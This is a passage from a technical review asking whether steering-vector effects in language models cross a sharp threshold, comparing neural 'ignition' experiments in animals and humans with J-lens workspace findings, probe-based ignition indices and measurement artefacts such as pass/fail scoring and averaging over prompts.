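van Vugt, Dagnino and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold for conscious report*, traced where a faint signal disappears. They trained monkeys to look towards a dim circle that appeared for 50 milliseconds on half of the trials, and towards a different spot if they saw no circle. The researchers recorded from V1, the first cortical area for vision, from V4, a later visual area, and from part of the prefrontal cortex. For each area, they divided the activity on missed trials by the activity on detected trials with the same contrast.

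For the faintest circles, this fraction was 46% in V1 and only 14% in V4, so most of the signal disappeared early. For the clearest circles, it was still 83% in V4 but fell to 22% in prefrontal cortex. A missed clear circle evoked at least as much activity in V1 and V4 as a detected faint one, so the strength of the visual response didn't determine whether the monkey reported the circle. Prefrontal activity separated detected from missed circles at every contrast, although these neurons also help to plan the eye movement the monkey used to report the circle.

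Electrical stimulation of V1 gave a similar result without any picture. V4 responded more strongly on trials when the monkeys reported an illusory spot of light. As the current increased, the fraction of V4 activity on missed trials rose from 16% to 83%, which again implies that stronger signals can fail at a later stage.

To explain these results, van Vugt and colleagues built a model with five variables, one for the visual relay in the thalamus and four for successive cortical areas. Strong mutual connections between the parietal and frontal areas correspond to w in the single unit. Activity there sustains itself if it exceeds a threshold and otherwise dies away. Random fluctuations occasionally ignite the model without a stimulus, much as the monkeys reported a circle on about 5% to 10% of blank trials. In the monkeys, brain and pupil measurements taken before the stimulus predicted the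 outcome somewhat better than chance, which suggests that the threshold depends partly on the animal's state when the stimulus arrives.

The model shows that ignition could produce such data, but it doesn't establish where the switch is. *The Neural and Computational Architecture of Feedback Dynamics in Mouse Cortex* (2024) analyses two detection experiments in mice and reaches a different conclusion with another small model. It finds that prefrontal cortex was necessary for the late activity in V1, but acted only through parietal cortex, which was decisive.

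### How many neurons does a mouse notice?

The nearest equivalent of steering in the brain is activating chosen neurons directly. Researchers can make neurons in a living mouse sensitive to light, then switch on individual cells with a laser. This bypasses the eyes or whiskers, just as steering bypasses the prompt.

In *Cortical layer–specific critical dynamics triggering perception*, Marshel, Kim and colleagues (2019) showed mice vertical and horizontal stripes and found groups of about 30 neurons that preferred one orientation. They then activated such a group without showing any stripes. Other neurons with the same preference tended to become active too, and trained mice responded as if they had seen the corresponding stripes. Activity spread this way only when at least a critical number of neurons were stimulated. It spread even in untrained mice, though training strengthened the effect.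 Smaller groups were enough in layer 5, a deep layer of the cortex, than in the shallower layer 2/3.

Dalgleish, Russell and colleagues (2020), in *How many neurons are sufficient for perception of cortical activity?*, measured a full dose-response curve. They trained mice to lick when they noticed the activation of neurons in the part of the cortex that processes whisker touch. They then targeted groups of 5 to 200 neurons in random order and used imaging to count how many cells had responded. The average curves from 11 sessions reached

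- 10% of their range at about 14 neurons,
- 50% at about 22 neurons, and
- 90% at about 37 neurons.

Raising the chance of a lick from 10% to 90% took a 2.6-fold increase in the number of activated neurons, equivalent to a Hill curve with n of about 4.6. At the midpoint, each additional neuron raised the chance of a lick by about 5 percentage points. When the researchers fitted one curve to all sessions, the slope was only 3 points per neuron, as expected if the threshold differs between sessions.

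The surrounding network didn't ignite, despite the steep behavioural curve. As Dalgleish and colleagues activated more neurons, more of the neighbouring cells became less active than usual, while the share with increased activity didn't grow significantly. The number of directly activated neurons predicted licking well, but activity in the neighbours didn't. The steepness might come from amplification elsewhere in the brain, or from the mouse's decision to lick only when the signal stands out from the background. The threshold also depended on practice. With small groups of neurons, detection rose from 17% in one session to 28% in the next, and changing the neurons between sessions made no significant difference to the improvement.

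A more recent experiment is evidence against a critical number. Ribeiro, Siddiqui and colleagues (2026), in *Critical scaling of cortical ensembles without cooperative amplification*, stimulated 1 to 16 neurons in the visual cortex of awake mice. The response of the surrounding network grew roughly as the 0.285th power of the number of evoked spikes, so ten times as many spikes would only about double the response. They found no group size at which joint activation produced extra amplification. However, Marshel and colleagues' experiment used groups of about 30 neurons, so a threshold could still exist between 16 and 30.

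Less selective stimulation can produce a more gradual effect. *A latent pool of neurons silenced by sensory-evoked inhibition can be recruited* (2024) describes an experiment that used light to activate many neurons at once, making mice report whisker touches that hadn't happened. An index of these false reports rose from 0.02 without light to 0.11 at 10 milliwatts and 0.23 at 30, then levelled off. The experiment tested only four powers and its results varied, so it doesn't rule out a threshold in individual mice, but it shows that artificial activation needn't have an obvious all-or-nothing effect.

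### Perceiving or reporting

Most of these experiments ask participants to report what they perceive, which requires a decision. Someone who sees a digit can also remember it, judge it and prepare a response, so a late surge in brain activity might reflect these processes rather than perception.

In *Neural signatures of visual awareness independent of postperceptual processing*, Cohen, Dembski and colleagues (2024) tested this with masked faces and 25 participants. In one condition, participants reported whether they saw each face. In the other, they watched for an occasional green ring and didn't have to respond to the faces. The P3b, the part of the P3 that researchers most often link to awareness, rose nonlinearly in the first condition and disappeared in the second. An earlier response over the front and centre of the head, at about 250 to 300 milliseconds, rose nonlinearly in both conditions.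 An even earlier visual response grew roughly in proportion to the delay.

Sergent and colleagues found something similar for sounds. In a separate session, their participants did unrelated tasks while the vowels played. The P3 disappeared, but other late activity remained and still showed the two-state pattern. This activity also helped predict whether participants would say they had the sound in mind when the experimenters interrupted them at random. Kronemer, Morgan and colleagues (2022) avoided reports by using eye measurements to infer whether people had seen a stimulus. They also found responses in a broad set of areas, including the frontal eye fields.

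The switch is therefore unlikely to come from reporting alone, but much of the P3 in the masked-digit experiment was probably due to the task. Cohen and colleagues also note that the remaining response in their study comes earlier than workspace theory predicts. Participants who don't have to report a face may still silently name it or think about it, so even these designs can't separate perception from everything that follows it.

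### Is awareness graded?

Some evidence suggests intermediate levels of awareness. In *Feature-Based Attentional Weighting and Re-weighting in the Absence of Visual Awareness* (2021), participants judged the orientation of striped patterns and rated how well they had seen them. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, their sensitivity was 0.79 with almost full awareness, 0.71 with partial awareness and 0.52 with none, which looks more gradual than all-or-none.

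Supporters of ignition can reply that entry into the workspace is all-or-none even if its contents vary in strength. Dehaene and Naccache take this position, and in Sergent and colleagues' two-state model, activity in the high state also grows with loudness. The reply is reasonable, but it makes ignition harder to refute, because a rating of partial awareness then counts against the theory only if internal activity on single trials lies between the two states.

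Yes-or-no reports can also exaggerate the gap. *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness* (2025) tested people who were attending to something else when an unexpected line appeared. As a group, those who denied noticing anything could still answer questions about the line better than chance, and participants overall were reluctant to say they had noticed something. Such caution can turn a weak but real impression into a "no". It can't easily explain why brain responses fall into two groups when nobody has to report anything, which makes Sergent and colleagues' second session particularly important.

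### The Cogitate test

In an adversarial collaboration, supporters of rival theories agree in advance which results would count against each. *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025) reports the Cogitate Consortium's test of workspace theory against integrated information theory, which places consciousness mainly towards the back of the cortex. The consortium used functional MRI, magnetic sensors and electrodes inside the brain to measure the brain activity of 256 people.

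Workspace theory predicted ignition in prefrontal cortex when a picture appeared and again when it disappeared, because both events should update the workspace. The consortium found the first response but generally not the second. *Beyond Cortical Signatures* (2026) argues that insensitive measurements can't explain the missing response, because the same prefrontal sites responded strongly to the picture's appearance and other regions responded to its disappearance. A central prediction of integrated information theory also failed, because the consortium didn't find the sustained synchronisation that the theory had predicted at the back of the cortex.

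Supporters of workspace theory have published their own interpretation of the data. One possible defence is that a picture's disappearance needn't enter the workspace if people aren't paying attention to it, but the theory would then lose a clear prediction. The result is less damaging on the question of thresholds, because the pictures were clearly visible and the test concerned where and when ignition occurs, not whether activity jumps as a stimulus gets stronger. *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026) describes plans to test the two theories in monkeys and mice as well.

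### Signatures to look for in another system

A test for ignition outside the brain should check for five signatures using the same content at the same strength. None of the experiments above tested all five at once.

| Signature | What to measure | Simpler explanation to rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Nonlinearity in late but not early stages | Activity at every stage, with small steps in strength; early stages rise gradually and late ones jump | The jump arises only when the system turns its activity into a response |
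| Bimodality at the threshold | Late internal activity over many trials at one strength; it forms two groups, and variation peaks there | The response allows only two values, or the trials mix stimuli with different thresholds |
| Competition | Two contents presented together; when one enters, the other enters less often or later | Any added input makes performance worse |
| Persistence | Activity after the stimulus ends, or separate switching points for rising and falling strength | The input is still present, or activity simply decays slowly |
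| Wide availability | Several unrelated tasks; all can use the content once it passes the same threshold | A switch serves only one task, or strong input disrupts every task |

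## The third view: concepts ignite in language models

On the third view, a language model has something like the brain's workspace, and steering has a threshold because a concept must reach a critical strength to enter it. The strongest version of this hypothesis makes three claims. Below the critical strength, a steering vector disturbs the activations, but the disturbance fades in later layers. Above that strength, later layers amplify the concept to a high level that hardly depends on the dose. Every process that reads from the workspace can then use the concept, so the model's behavior changes on many tasks at the same steering strength.

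Nobody defends every part of this view. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, argue that Anthropic's Claude models have a workspace. They also report a sharp switch where the workspace begins, but they produced the switch with mixed inputs, not steering vectors. Rahbar (2026), in *The Ignition Index*, claims that attention makes information appear abruptly from one layer to the next. Dehaene and Naccache accept much of the analogy with the brain but consider ignition unproven. Extending any of these positions to steering is an inference.

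### The Jacobian lens and the J-space

Gurnee and colleagues looked for representations that a model can put into words, because researchers who study people usually treat the ability to report something as the sign of awareness. Their method, the Jacobian lens or J-lens, is based on how a tiny change to the residual stream at layer ℓ and token position t alters the final activations at that position and all later ones. For a small enough change, this relation is linear, and a matrix of derivatives called the Jacobian describes it.

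The Jacobian for a single prompt mixes the model's general tendency to mention a concept with whatever it happens to do with the concept in that prompt. To isolate the general tendency, Gurnee and colleagues averaged over 1,000 prompts, all positions t and all positions t′ from t onwards:

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t

They then multiplied J_ℓ by W, the matrix that turns final activations into logits. Each row of the result is a J-lens vector, and there is one for every token in the vocabulary. A small push along the vector for "lemon" makes the model more likely, on average, to write "lemon" now or later. To read an activation h, they computed

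lens(h) = softmax(W · norm(J_ℓ h))

and ranked the tokens by their scores. In one test, they told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to concentrate on citrus fruits while it copied a sentence about a painting. In the middle of the word "crookedly", the top-ranked token across a range of layers was "orange". In the last few layers it was the next piece of "crookedly".

The J-space consists of all combinations of a few J-lens vectors, usually at most 25, with no negative weights. Without a limit on the number of vectors, the combinations could describe almost any activation, because the vocabulary has more tokens than the residual stream has dimensions. The J-space part accounts for no more than 10% of the variation in activations, but swapping or removing it changes the model's reports and its multi-step reasoning.

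Gurnee and colleagues number layers from 0 to 100 by relative depth. Before about layer 38, J-lens readings are mostly noise. From there to about layer 92, the readings show abstract content that persists from token to token. After that, they show the token the model is about to write. The researchers call the middle range the workspace.

The lens also bears on the second view. If normal activations lay on perfectly flat plateaus, tiny changes would have no effect, the Jacobian would be zero and the lens would show nothing. Since the lens does work, the plateaus must have some slope, at least on average. The lens can't show how much, because the normalisation step removes the overall size of J_ℓ h. The Jacobian also describes only tiny changes, so the lens can identify which concepts are in the workspace but not whether they entered gradually or suddenly.

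### Two countries in one word

Workspace theory predicts that an ambiguous input settles into one interpretation as it enters the workspace. To test this, Gurnee and colleagues used sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit", followed by a country. They replaced the country's embedding, the vector a token has before the first layer, with a mixture of the embeddings of two countries:

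e = (1 − m) · e_B + m · e_A

They raised the proportion m from 0, which is purely country B, to 1, which is purely country A. With 16 pairs of countries and 40 sentences, this gave 640 trials. At every layer they recorded the activation at the mixed token and calculated its position on the straight line between the two pure activations:

share = (h(m) − h_B) · (h_A − h_B) / ‖h_A − h_B‖²

The share is 0 for pure B and 1 for pure A at every layer. This measure doesn't use the J-lens.

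In early layers, the share rose roughly in proportion to m. From about layer 38, it stayed close to 0 until m reached a threshold, then switched to nearly 1. The switch was about equally sharp in all later layers. The threshold varied from trial to trial, and averaging the curves directly would have blurred the switches, so the researchers first aligned the curves at their thresholds.

The J-lens readings changed at a similar depth. In the first layers, neither country ranked high. A few layers later, a country appeared only if the input was clear. By layer 38, one of the two appeared even for the most ambiguous mixtures.

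Gurnee and colleagues measured the sharpness of the switch by how much m had to change for the share to go from 10% to 90%. This width fell steeply between about layers 21 and 42. They measured it separately for the part of the activation along the two countries' J-lens vectors and for what remained after they removed the 16 strongest J-lens vectors. The switch was somewhat narrower in the J-space part and reached its final sharpness at an earlier layer. We would expect this if the switch in the J-space part caused the switch in the rest, but the researchers only observed the two parts and didn't test whether the rest would still switch if they held the J-space part constant.

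They also looked for bimodality. For each pair of countries, they chose the value of m at which the responses were most ambiguous on average, then plotted the shares from all trials. In early layers, most shares were near 0.5. About halfway through the model, the shares for the J-space part had split into two groups, near 0 and near 1, while those for the rest of the activation still included many intermediate values. By the middle of the workspace range, the shares for both parts had split, though the split was cleaner for the J-space part.

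This is weaker evidence than the bimodality in brain recordings. Sergent and colleagues presented the same sounds repeatedly, but the two groups here come from different sentences. Repeating one mixture in one sentence would give the same activations each time, apart from rounding errors, because a forward pass (the computation of one token) has no built-in randomness.

Two groups can also appear without two stable states. Suppose the share follows a smooth S-shaped curve, with its midpoint at m = 0.45 for one sentence and 0.55 for another, and the researchers test both at m = 0.5. If the curve takes a change of 0.5 in m to rise from 10% to 90%, the shares are 0.61 and 0.39. If the curve takes a change of only 0.05, the shares are 0.99 and 0.01, which looks all-or-none even though the curves are still smooth. The bimodality therefore adds little to the finding that the switch is sharp.

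The sharpness of the switch is still the best evidence for the third view. The first view has difficulty explaining it because the switch appears in the activations about a third of the way through the model, long before logits are converted to probabilities.

### Tenfold amplification

Ignition also requires amplification. Gurnee and colleagues looked for it by feeding a vector of length 1 into the next layer's feed-forward network and measuring the length of the output. They calculated the gain by dividing this length by the typical output length for random directions.

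The gain for J-lens vectors was close to 1 before the workspace, rose to about 10 within it and fell again in the final layers. The gain for the directions that single neurons write to the residual stream stayed near 1 throughout. Sparse autoencoder features had a higher gain the more closely they matched a few J-lens vectors. In the early workspace layers, the best-matching features had a higher gain than the J-lens vectors, which suggests that the J-lens only approximates the directions that the model amplifies most.

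High gain alone is not enough for self-amplification, because gain measures the size of the output vector but not whether it points in the same direction as the input. A feed-forward network could respond to "lemon" with a large output that represents "yellow" or "sour".

For a concept to ignite, the gain would also have to depend on the dose, so that weak additions fade and strong ones grow. If a layer multiplied every addition by 10, strengths of 0.1 and 0.2 would become 1 and 2, with no threshold. Gurnee and colleagues tested each direction at only one length and without the rest of a normal activation, and they describe the result as a first approximation.

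In another analysis, they found that features aligned with the J-space are active less often than average but more strongly, at least in the second half of the workspace. They call this consistent with all-or-nothing ignition. We would also expect this pattern from any feature for a specific concept, since such a concept is absent from most texts and prominent in a few. They observed some competition for the J-space but consider it unclear whether this resembles the sharp, competitive ignition in the brain.

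### What would count as a demonstration

Dehaene and Naccache wrote the first draft of their commentary before Gurnee and colleagues added the experiment with mixed countries. They wrote that ignition "remains to be fully demonstrated" because the evidence didn't yet show a nonlinear, competitive and all-or-none entry into the workspace. They proposed a direct test for models that can process images. Researchers would show the model a picture at increasing contrast and record early layers and the J-space. On their theory, the early response should grow steadily, while the J-space response should stay low and then switch on. At the threshold contrast, repeated runs should fall into two groups.

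They also proposed testing whether concepts compete for room in the workspace. If room is limited, one concept should make it harder for another to enter. Gurnee and colleagues tested this by asking the model to think about two things while it copied a sentence.

When both tasks were concepts, citrus fruits and farm animals, they hardly interfered. At tokens where one was among the ten highest-ranked J-lens words, the other was too in 46% of cases, compared with 53% in a control that took the second concept from a separate prompt. When one task was a concept and the other was to work out 3² − 2, they shared a token in only 9% of cases, compared with 29% in the control. Even then, both usually appeared somewhere in the answer. The largest drop was for the result of the calculation, which appeared in 72% of trials instead of 95%.

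Long lists of words showed a clearer limit. When the words were unrelated, the J-space held only about six at a time across all workspace layers, and one or two in any single layer. When a list changed from animals to colours, the colours replaced the animals almost at once.

Dehaene and Naccache added these results to the final version. They write that ambiguity in the early layers quickly gives way to an all-or-none representation in the J-space, and that the system has a limited capacity, though its limits may differ from those in people. They kept the statement that ignition has not yet been fully demonstrated.

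The new experiments leave gaps. The mixed countries show a gradual early response and then a late switch, but the researchers varied which country the input represented, not how strongly it represented one. The competition results are mixed, and there was almost no competition when one concept was added alongside another, which is the case most like steering.

A steering experiment could come close to the proposed test by adding one concept's vector in an early layer at many closely spaced strengths and recording how strongly the concept appears in the J-space of later layers. Gurnee and colleagues injected J-lens vectors at a range of strengths, but measured whether the model reported the concept, not whether later layers switched.

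### Is there one workspace to enter?

Ignition also presupposes a single workspace that contents enter by a common route. Anthropic invited other researchers to comment as well, and published their responses with Dehaene and Naccache's in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026).

Butlin, Shiller, Plunkett and Long, who study the possible consciousness and moral status of AI, distinguish a set of privileged representations from a unified stream of them. They find strong evidence that some representations are available for reports and flexible reasoning, but think these may become available through many separate mechanisms, such as one for arithmetic and another for creative writing. They note that nobody yet knows how information enters the supposed workspace. If it enters by many routes, each could have its own threshold, so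 steering could start to affect different tasks at different strengths.

They also warn that the J-lens may make J-space vectors look more alike than they are. The method selects directions that have a large effect on what the model writes, so these directions should also have large effects inside the network. The tenfold gain is therefore weaker evidence for a single broadcasting system, though this selection doesn't explain why the gain rises and falls with depth.

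Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, is convinced that models keep intermediate results in a kind of working memory and that the J-lens gives partial access to it. He is less sure about the more detailed claims about its structure, including the switch at the workspace's start, and suspects that some may have other explanations or may not hold in other models. He takes no strong position on whether this memory resembles a global workspace.

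With two colleagues, Nanda repeated several of the experiments on Qwen 3.6 27B. Swapping J-lens vectors changed the model's reports, but only weakly. The layers divided less cleanly into groups than in Claude, with two or three overlapping bands where Gurnee and colleagues had found one workspace. Tests on poetry and arithmetic failed. Nanda thinks this could be due to the weaker model or to mistakes in the replication. He does not list the experiment with mixed countries among those repeated, so the main evidence for ignition still comes from one laboratory.

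### The Ignition Index

Rahbar's evidence covers many more models but measures something different. Del Cul and colleagues plotted the brain's response against the delay of the mask, which is a kind of dose. Rahbar plots information against depth in the network. For each layer, he trained a simple classifier, or probe, to read a property such as grammatical correctness from the residual stream. He then fitted an S-shaped curve to the probe's accuracy across the layers:

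accuracy(ℓ) = y_min + (y_max − y_min) / (1 + e^(−β(ℓ − ℓ₀)))

Here ℓ₀ is the layer at the midpoint, and the steepness β is the Ignition Index. Rahbar computed the index for 12 models on seven language tasks, at six input strengths that he set by hiding different shares of the words.

A high index means that the property becomes readable within a few layers. This could happen because one layer computes the property, even if there is no threshold for input strength. As a control, Rahbar shuffled the labels, which lowered the average index from 113.1 to 11.8. The index therefore reflects real information about language, but the control doesn't show that the information ignites.

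Rahbar tested four predictions that he had fixed in advance.

| Prediction | Result |
|---|---|
| Huginn, which applies the same block of layers repeatedly, has the highest index, and Mamba, which has no attention, the lowest | Partly confirmed: standard transformers 130.0, Huginn 111.0, Mamba 68.7 |
| Within a model family, the index rises with size | Not confirmed: GPT-2 rose from 104.7 to 147.9, then fell to 135.3 in the largest model |
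| The index rises with the strength of the input | Not confirmed: several models had their highest values at low or intermediate strengths |
| During training, the index jumps when the model forms induction heads, which continue repeated patterns | Partly confirmed: one Pythia model jumped, but much earlier than predicted, and a larger one showed no clear jump |

The gap between standard transformers and Mamba is the main positive result. Rahbar attributes it to attention, which he compares to broadcasting in a workspace. But the two groups overlap, since the smallest Pythia model scored 60.5, below both Mamba models. The size of the gap also depends on how the results are averaged. Rahbar averages over individual fits and gets 130.0 for standard transformers and 68.7 for Mamba, a difference of 89%. Averaging the values he lists for each model gives about 149 and 95, a difference of 57%.

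A more basic problem is that the data cannot support an index this high. By Rahbar's formula, accuracy goes from 10% to 90% of its rise within 4.39/β layers. For the average index of 113, that is 0.04 layers, but the probes can only measure accuracy at whole layers. If the midpoint lies halfway between layers 10 and 11, the curve has completed 0.7% of its rise at layer 10 when β = 10, and 0.005% when β = 20. With 2,000 test sentences, the sampling error in accuracy is about one percentage point, so the data could not distinguish these two curves from each other or from any steeper one.

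The units of the width are not entirely clear. In the formula it is a number of layers, but in the main results it is a share of the model's depth. If it is a share, an index of 113 means 4% of the depth, or about one layer in a 24-layer model, which is still at the limit of what the probes can resolve. The published widths fit neither interpretation. Gemma 2 2B has an average index of 204 but a listed width of 3.8. This may be because a few very gradual curves dominate an average of widths.

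Rahbar capped the fitted slopes at 300, and 23% of the fits reached that cap. Most of these were at low input strengths, where accuracy was near chance and there was little for the curve to fit. Without the capped fits, the average slope falls to 77.2 for standard transformers and 36.4 for Mamba. The ratio between the two averages grows slightly, so the cap didn't create the gap, but most of the remaining values are probably still too high to interpret as exact slopes.

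The third prediction, which failed, comes closest to the question of dose. But it concerns how input strength affects the steepness across layers, not whether the response to input strength has a threshold. Rahbar could use the same data to look for a threshold by fitting a curve to accuracy at one fixed layer across the six input strengths, although six points would show the curve's shape only roughly.

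### From mixed words to steering vectors

The experiment with mixed countries is more relevant to steering than the Ignition Index is, but mixing the inputs replaces one country with the other, whereas adding a steering vector leaves the original content in place.

A network could also switch sharply between two competing concepts without having a threshold for either one. If later layers suppressed the weaker of two countries, the response would switch near the point where both are equally strong, but a concept with no competitor would pass through those layers at any dose. The flat start that Louapre found for the Eiffel Tower requires a threshold for a concept on its own.

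The location of the intervention also differs. In Claude, the switch became sharp between about layers 21 and 42 on the scale of 100. Louapre added the steering vector at layer 15 of 32, or about 47 on that scale. It is uncertain whether Llama has a similar layout, but if it does, the vector was added after most of the sharpening, so the process that separates mixed countries is unlikely to explain the Eiffel Tower threshold.

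The stable regions described under the second view would also produce this kind of switch. Gurnee and colleagues themselves note its similarity to the jump that Janiak and colleagues found between prompts. No word in the training data is half one country and half another, so layers that correct unusual activations would push such a word towards the nearer country. This explanation doesn't require a workspace or broadcasting.

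If concepts ignite, J-space directions should also behave differently from others. The slightly earlier and sharper switch in the J-space supports this, but Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim found no sign that error correction works differently for J-lens directions in a Qwen model. The two results come from different tests on different models, so they don't directly contradict each other.

### Can depth replace a feedback loop?

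In the brain model, ignition depends on a feedback loop. A transformer has no such loop within a forward pass, because each layer runs once and passes its result on. Gurnee and colleagues reply that a stack of layers can act as a loop for as many steps as there are layers. If the layers have the same weights, the stack applies the same operation repeatedly, as a loop does.

The single unit from the previous section shows how this works. With strong feedback and an input of 2, each pass through the loop can be written as

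next x = S(8x − 4),

where S is the S-curve from before. Now let each layer of a stack carry out one pass. An activity of 0.55 grows to 0.60, 0.69, 0.82 and 0.93 over four layers, and an activity of 0.45 falls to 0.07. After six layers they are at 0.98 and 0.02, practically the same values that the loop reaches. No activity returns to an earlier layer.

However, a stack of layers has a fixed number of steps, while a loop could continue until the activity settles. In the example, an activity of 0.501 needs ten layers to reach 0.95, so a shorter stack leaves inputs very close to the tipping point at intermediate values. The example also works like the error correction described under the second view. If depth can replace a loop, ignition within a forward pass is difficult to distinguish from error correction by the shape of the switch alone.

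Generated text provides a real loop, because the model reads back each word it writes, so a concept can sustain itself for as long as the model keeps writing. Dehaene and Naccache accept both depth and generated text as partial substitutes for recurrence, but they count the lack of self-sustaining activity as a key difference from the brain. Gurnee and colleagues point out that the loop through text is narrow, because it carries only one token per step.

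Attention gives later tokens access to the internal results computed at earlier ones, so a concept can also remain available without staying active. This makes persistence difficult to test. If a steered model keeps writing about the Eiffel Tower after the researcher removes the vector, the cause could be the text already in its context or the stored results from earlier tokens rather than a self-sustaining state.

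Two studies compare systems with and without recurrence. Huginn loops through one block of layers within each forward pass, 32 times by default. When Rahbar fitted the curve across these repetitions instead of across depth, the index rose from 111.0 to 234.8. He concludes that recurrence does strengthen ignition when it is measured along the loop. But 234.8 is even further beyond what the probes can resolve, and it comes from a single model.

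Thornhill (2026), in *The Internal Dynamics of Decisions*, compared cortical recordings made during decisions with five language models working out multi-step answers. He separated changes driven by the input from changes generated by the system's own recurrence. Self-generated changes dominated in every brain recording, while input-driven changes dominated in every language model. The brain's self-generated activity strengthened as it committed to a perceptual decision. The language models showed no comparable stable state and committed to an answer only at the output layer.

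This counts against a full equivalence between depth and recurrence, but part of the difference may follow from the architecture. One of Thornhill's measures distinguished recurrent from feedforward networks in a control where both were equally accurate, so a feedforward language model might score low on it however sharply its layers switch. The late commitment is harder to reconcile with Gurnee and colleagues' results, where one country became dominant about a third of the way through the model. The tasks may explain the discrepancy, since recognising a country takes fewer steps than working out an answer.

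## Is the jump in the network or in the measurement?

All three views can explain a steep rise in the share of steered answers, but they predict different results from finer measurements. The table gives their predictions for one prompt and one concept vector, using the strongest version of ignition.

| Measurement | Smooth change inside | Error correction | Ignition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-odds against dose | Straight line from zero, levelling off at high doses | Nearly flat at first, then a steep rise | Nearly flat at first, then a jump to a level that hardly depends on the dose |
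| Activations in later layers | Change in proportion to the dose | Change little until the push leaves the plateau, with a sharper border at each layer | The concept fades below the critical strength and reaches a high level above it |
| Spread of trials at the half-maximal strength | One group around the middle | One group if the border is soft, two if it is sharp | Two groups with few trials in between |
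| Raising or lowering the dose during an answer, with the text held fixed | Same curve in both directions | Same curve in both directions | The concept stays on at doses too low to switch it on |

The last row needs a qualification because, if the researcher holds the text fixed, ignition can persist after the dose drops only through the cache. The cache stores the results that attention reads from earlier tokens.

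Log-odds that rise in a straight line from zero favour the view in the first column, activation plateaus favour the second, and the sharp switch between mixed countries is the best evidence for the third. But these results come from different models, vectors and layers, and many behavioural curves rely on measurements that can create or hide a jump.

### Pass/fail scores

Suppose a judge scores steered answers from 0 to 100, and the average score is 20 + 40α. Individual scores vary around this average with a standard deviation of 5, and an answer passes if it scores above 60. Between α = 0.8 and α = 1.2, the average score rises from 52 to 68, while the pass rate rises from 5% to 95%. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) states the general rule that a binary test measures the probability that a score exceeds a cutoff, and this probability can change sharply while the score changes smoothly.

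This problem became well known through a debate about "emergent abilities", skills that seemed to appear suddenly once a model passed a certain size. In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued that many of these jumps came from the choice of score. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) repeats their main contrast, in which exact-match scores jump while the probabilities of single tokens improve smoothly. For example, suppose an answer counts only if all ten of its tokens are right. As the chance of getting each token right rises from 70% to 80%, 90% and 99%, the chance of a correct answer rises from 3% to 11%, 35% and 90%.

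Later studies found jumps that remain under a continuous score. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tested models at many stages of training. The probability of the correct choice, like accuracy, began to improve only once the training loss fell below a certain level. The softmax is unlikely to explain this flat start, because at chance on a four-choice question (25%), the probability still responds to log-odds three quarters as strongly as it does at 50%. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, also disputes the claim that the jumps disappear under other scores, citing modular arithmetic and some translation tasks.

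*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) comes closest of these studies to testing for bimodality. It compared models trained from different random seeds and found that their exact-match results fell into two groups. The results still clustered when the researchers replaced exact match with a continuous score, the largest loss on any single token of the answer. The study covers training rather than steering, but the same check would work for steered answers.

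Behavioural scores can also make a change in formatting look like an abrupt change inside the model. *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026) reports a "phase transition" when steering makes a model more eager to use tools. Intermediate doses made performance worse, and higher doses led first to unstable formatting and then to a new, stable behaviour. If the scoring counts only well-formed tool calls, broken formatting could produce the dip even if the model's tendency to use tools rises steadily. Measuring log-odds or activations at each dose would show whether the internal change was abrupt.

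### Averages over prompts

Averaging across prompts can instead hide a jump. Suppose each prompt switches completely from off to on at its own threshold, and the thresholds follow a normal distribution with a mean of 1.0 and a standard deviation of 0.3. Then 16% of prompts have switched at a steering strength of 0.7, 50% at 1.0 and 84% at 1.3, so the average rises smoothly even though each prompt switches abruptly.

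This curve is almost the same as the one in the first view's example, where every prompt follows log-odds = −6 + 6α. That rule gives 14%, 50% and 86% at the same three strengths, and the curves never differ by more than about 2 percentage points. With 200 answers at each strength, the sampling error is up to 3.5 points, so researchers couldn't tell the two curves apart in most steering studies.

Converting the average to log-odds doesn't show whether individual prompts change smoothly or jump. At strengths of 0.4, 0.7, 1.0, 1.3 and 1.6, the log-odds of the average are −3.8, −1.7, 0, 1.7 and 3.8, which is close to a straight line. The belief model of Bigelow and colleagues fits averages better than it fits raw data, so their results are compatible with either a smooth change on every prompt or a separate jump on each one.

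The median, by contrast, jumps from off to on at exactly 1.0 in the example, even though some prompts switch earlier and others later. A steep rise in Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim's median curves therefore doesn't mean that all 30 prompts leave the plateau at the same angle.

Sampling many answers to the same prompt can help show whether every prompt follows the smooth rule or each has its own switch. If every prompt follows the smooth rule, about 10 of 20 answers to one prompt should contain the concept at a strength of 1.0. If each prompt has its own switch, all 20 answers should contain it for about half the prompts, and none should for the other half. This test works best with single-token answers, because longer answers can split into groups for another reason.

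### Feedback through the written text

As noted under the first view, an early mention of a concept can make later mentions more likely. The following derivation shows how this can split answers into two groups without any jump inside a forward pass. Its numbers are assumptions, not measurements. Let a model write five sentences, each of which is on-concept with

log-odds = −4 + 2m + 2k,

where m is the steering strength and k is the number of earlier on-concept sentences. For any given text, the log-odds change in a straight line with m.

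At m = 1, the first sentence has log-odds of −2, or a 12% chance of being on-concept. The chance stays at 12% until the first on-concept sentence appears, so about 53% of texts (0.88⁵) never contain one. The chance for the next sentence rises to 50% after one on-concept sentence, 88% after two and 98% after three, so texts that contain one tend to contain more.

All the texts come from the same prompt at the same steering strength. After five sentences, 53% of them have a 12% chance that a sixth sentence would be on-concept, 31% have a chance of 88% or more, and the other 16% have a 50% chance. The split is less clear in the number of on-concept sentences, because the concept first appears at different points in different texts. About 53% of texts have none, 16% have one, and each higher count accounts for 5% to 10%.

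| Strength m | Fifth sentence on-concept, without feedback | Fifth sentence on-concept, with feedback | Texts that never start, with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 3% | 91% |
| 0.5 | 5% | 12% | 78% |
| 1 | 12% | 37% | 53% |
| 1.5 | 27% | 74% | 21% |
| 2 | 50% | 96% | 3% |

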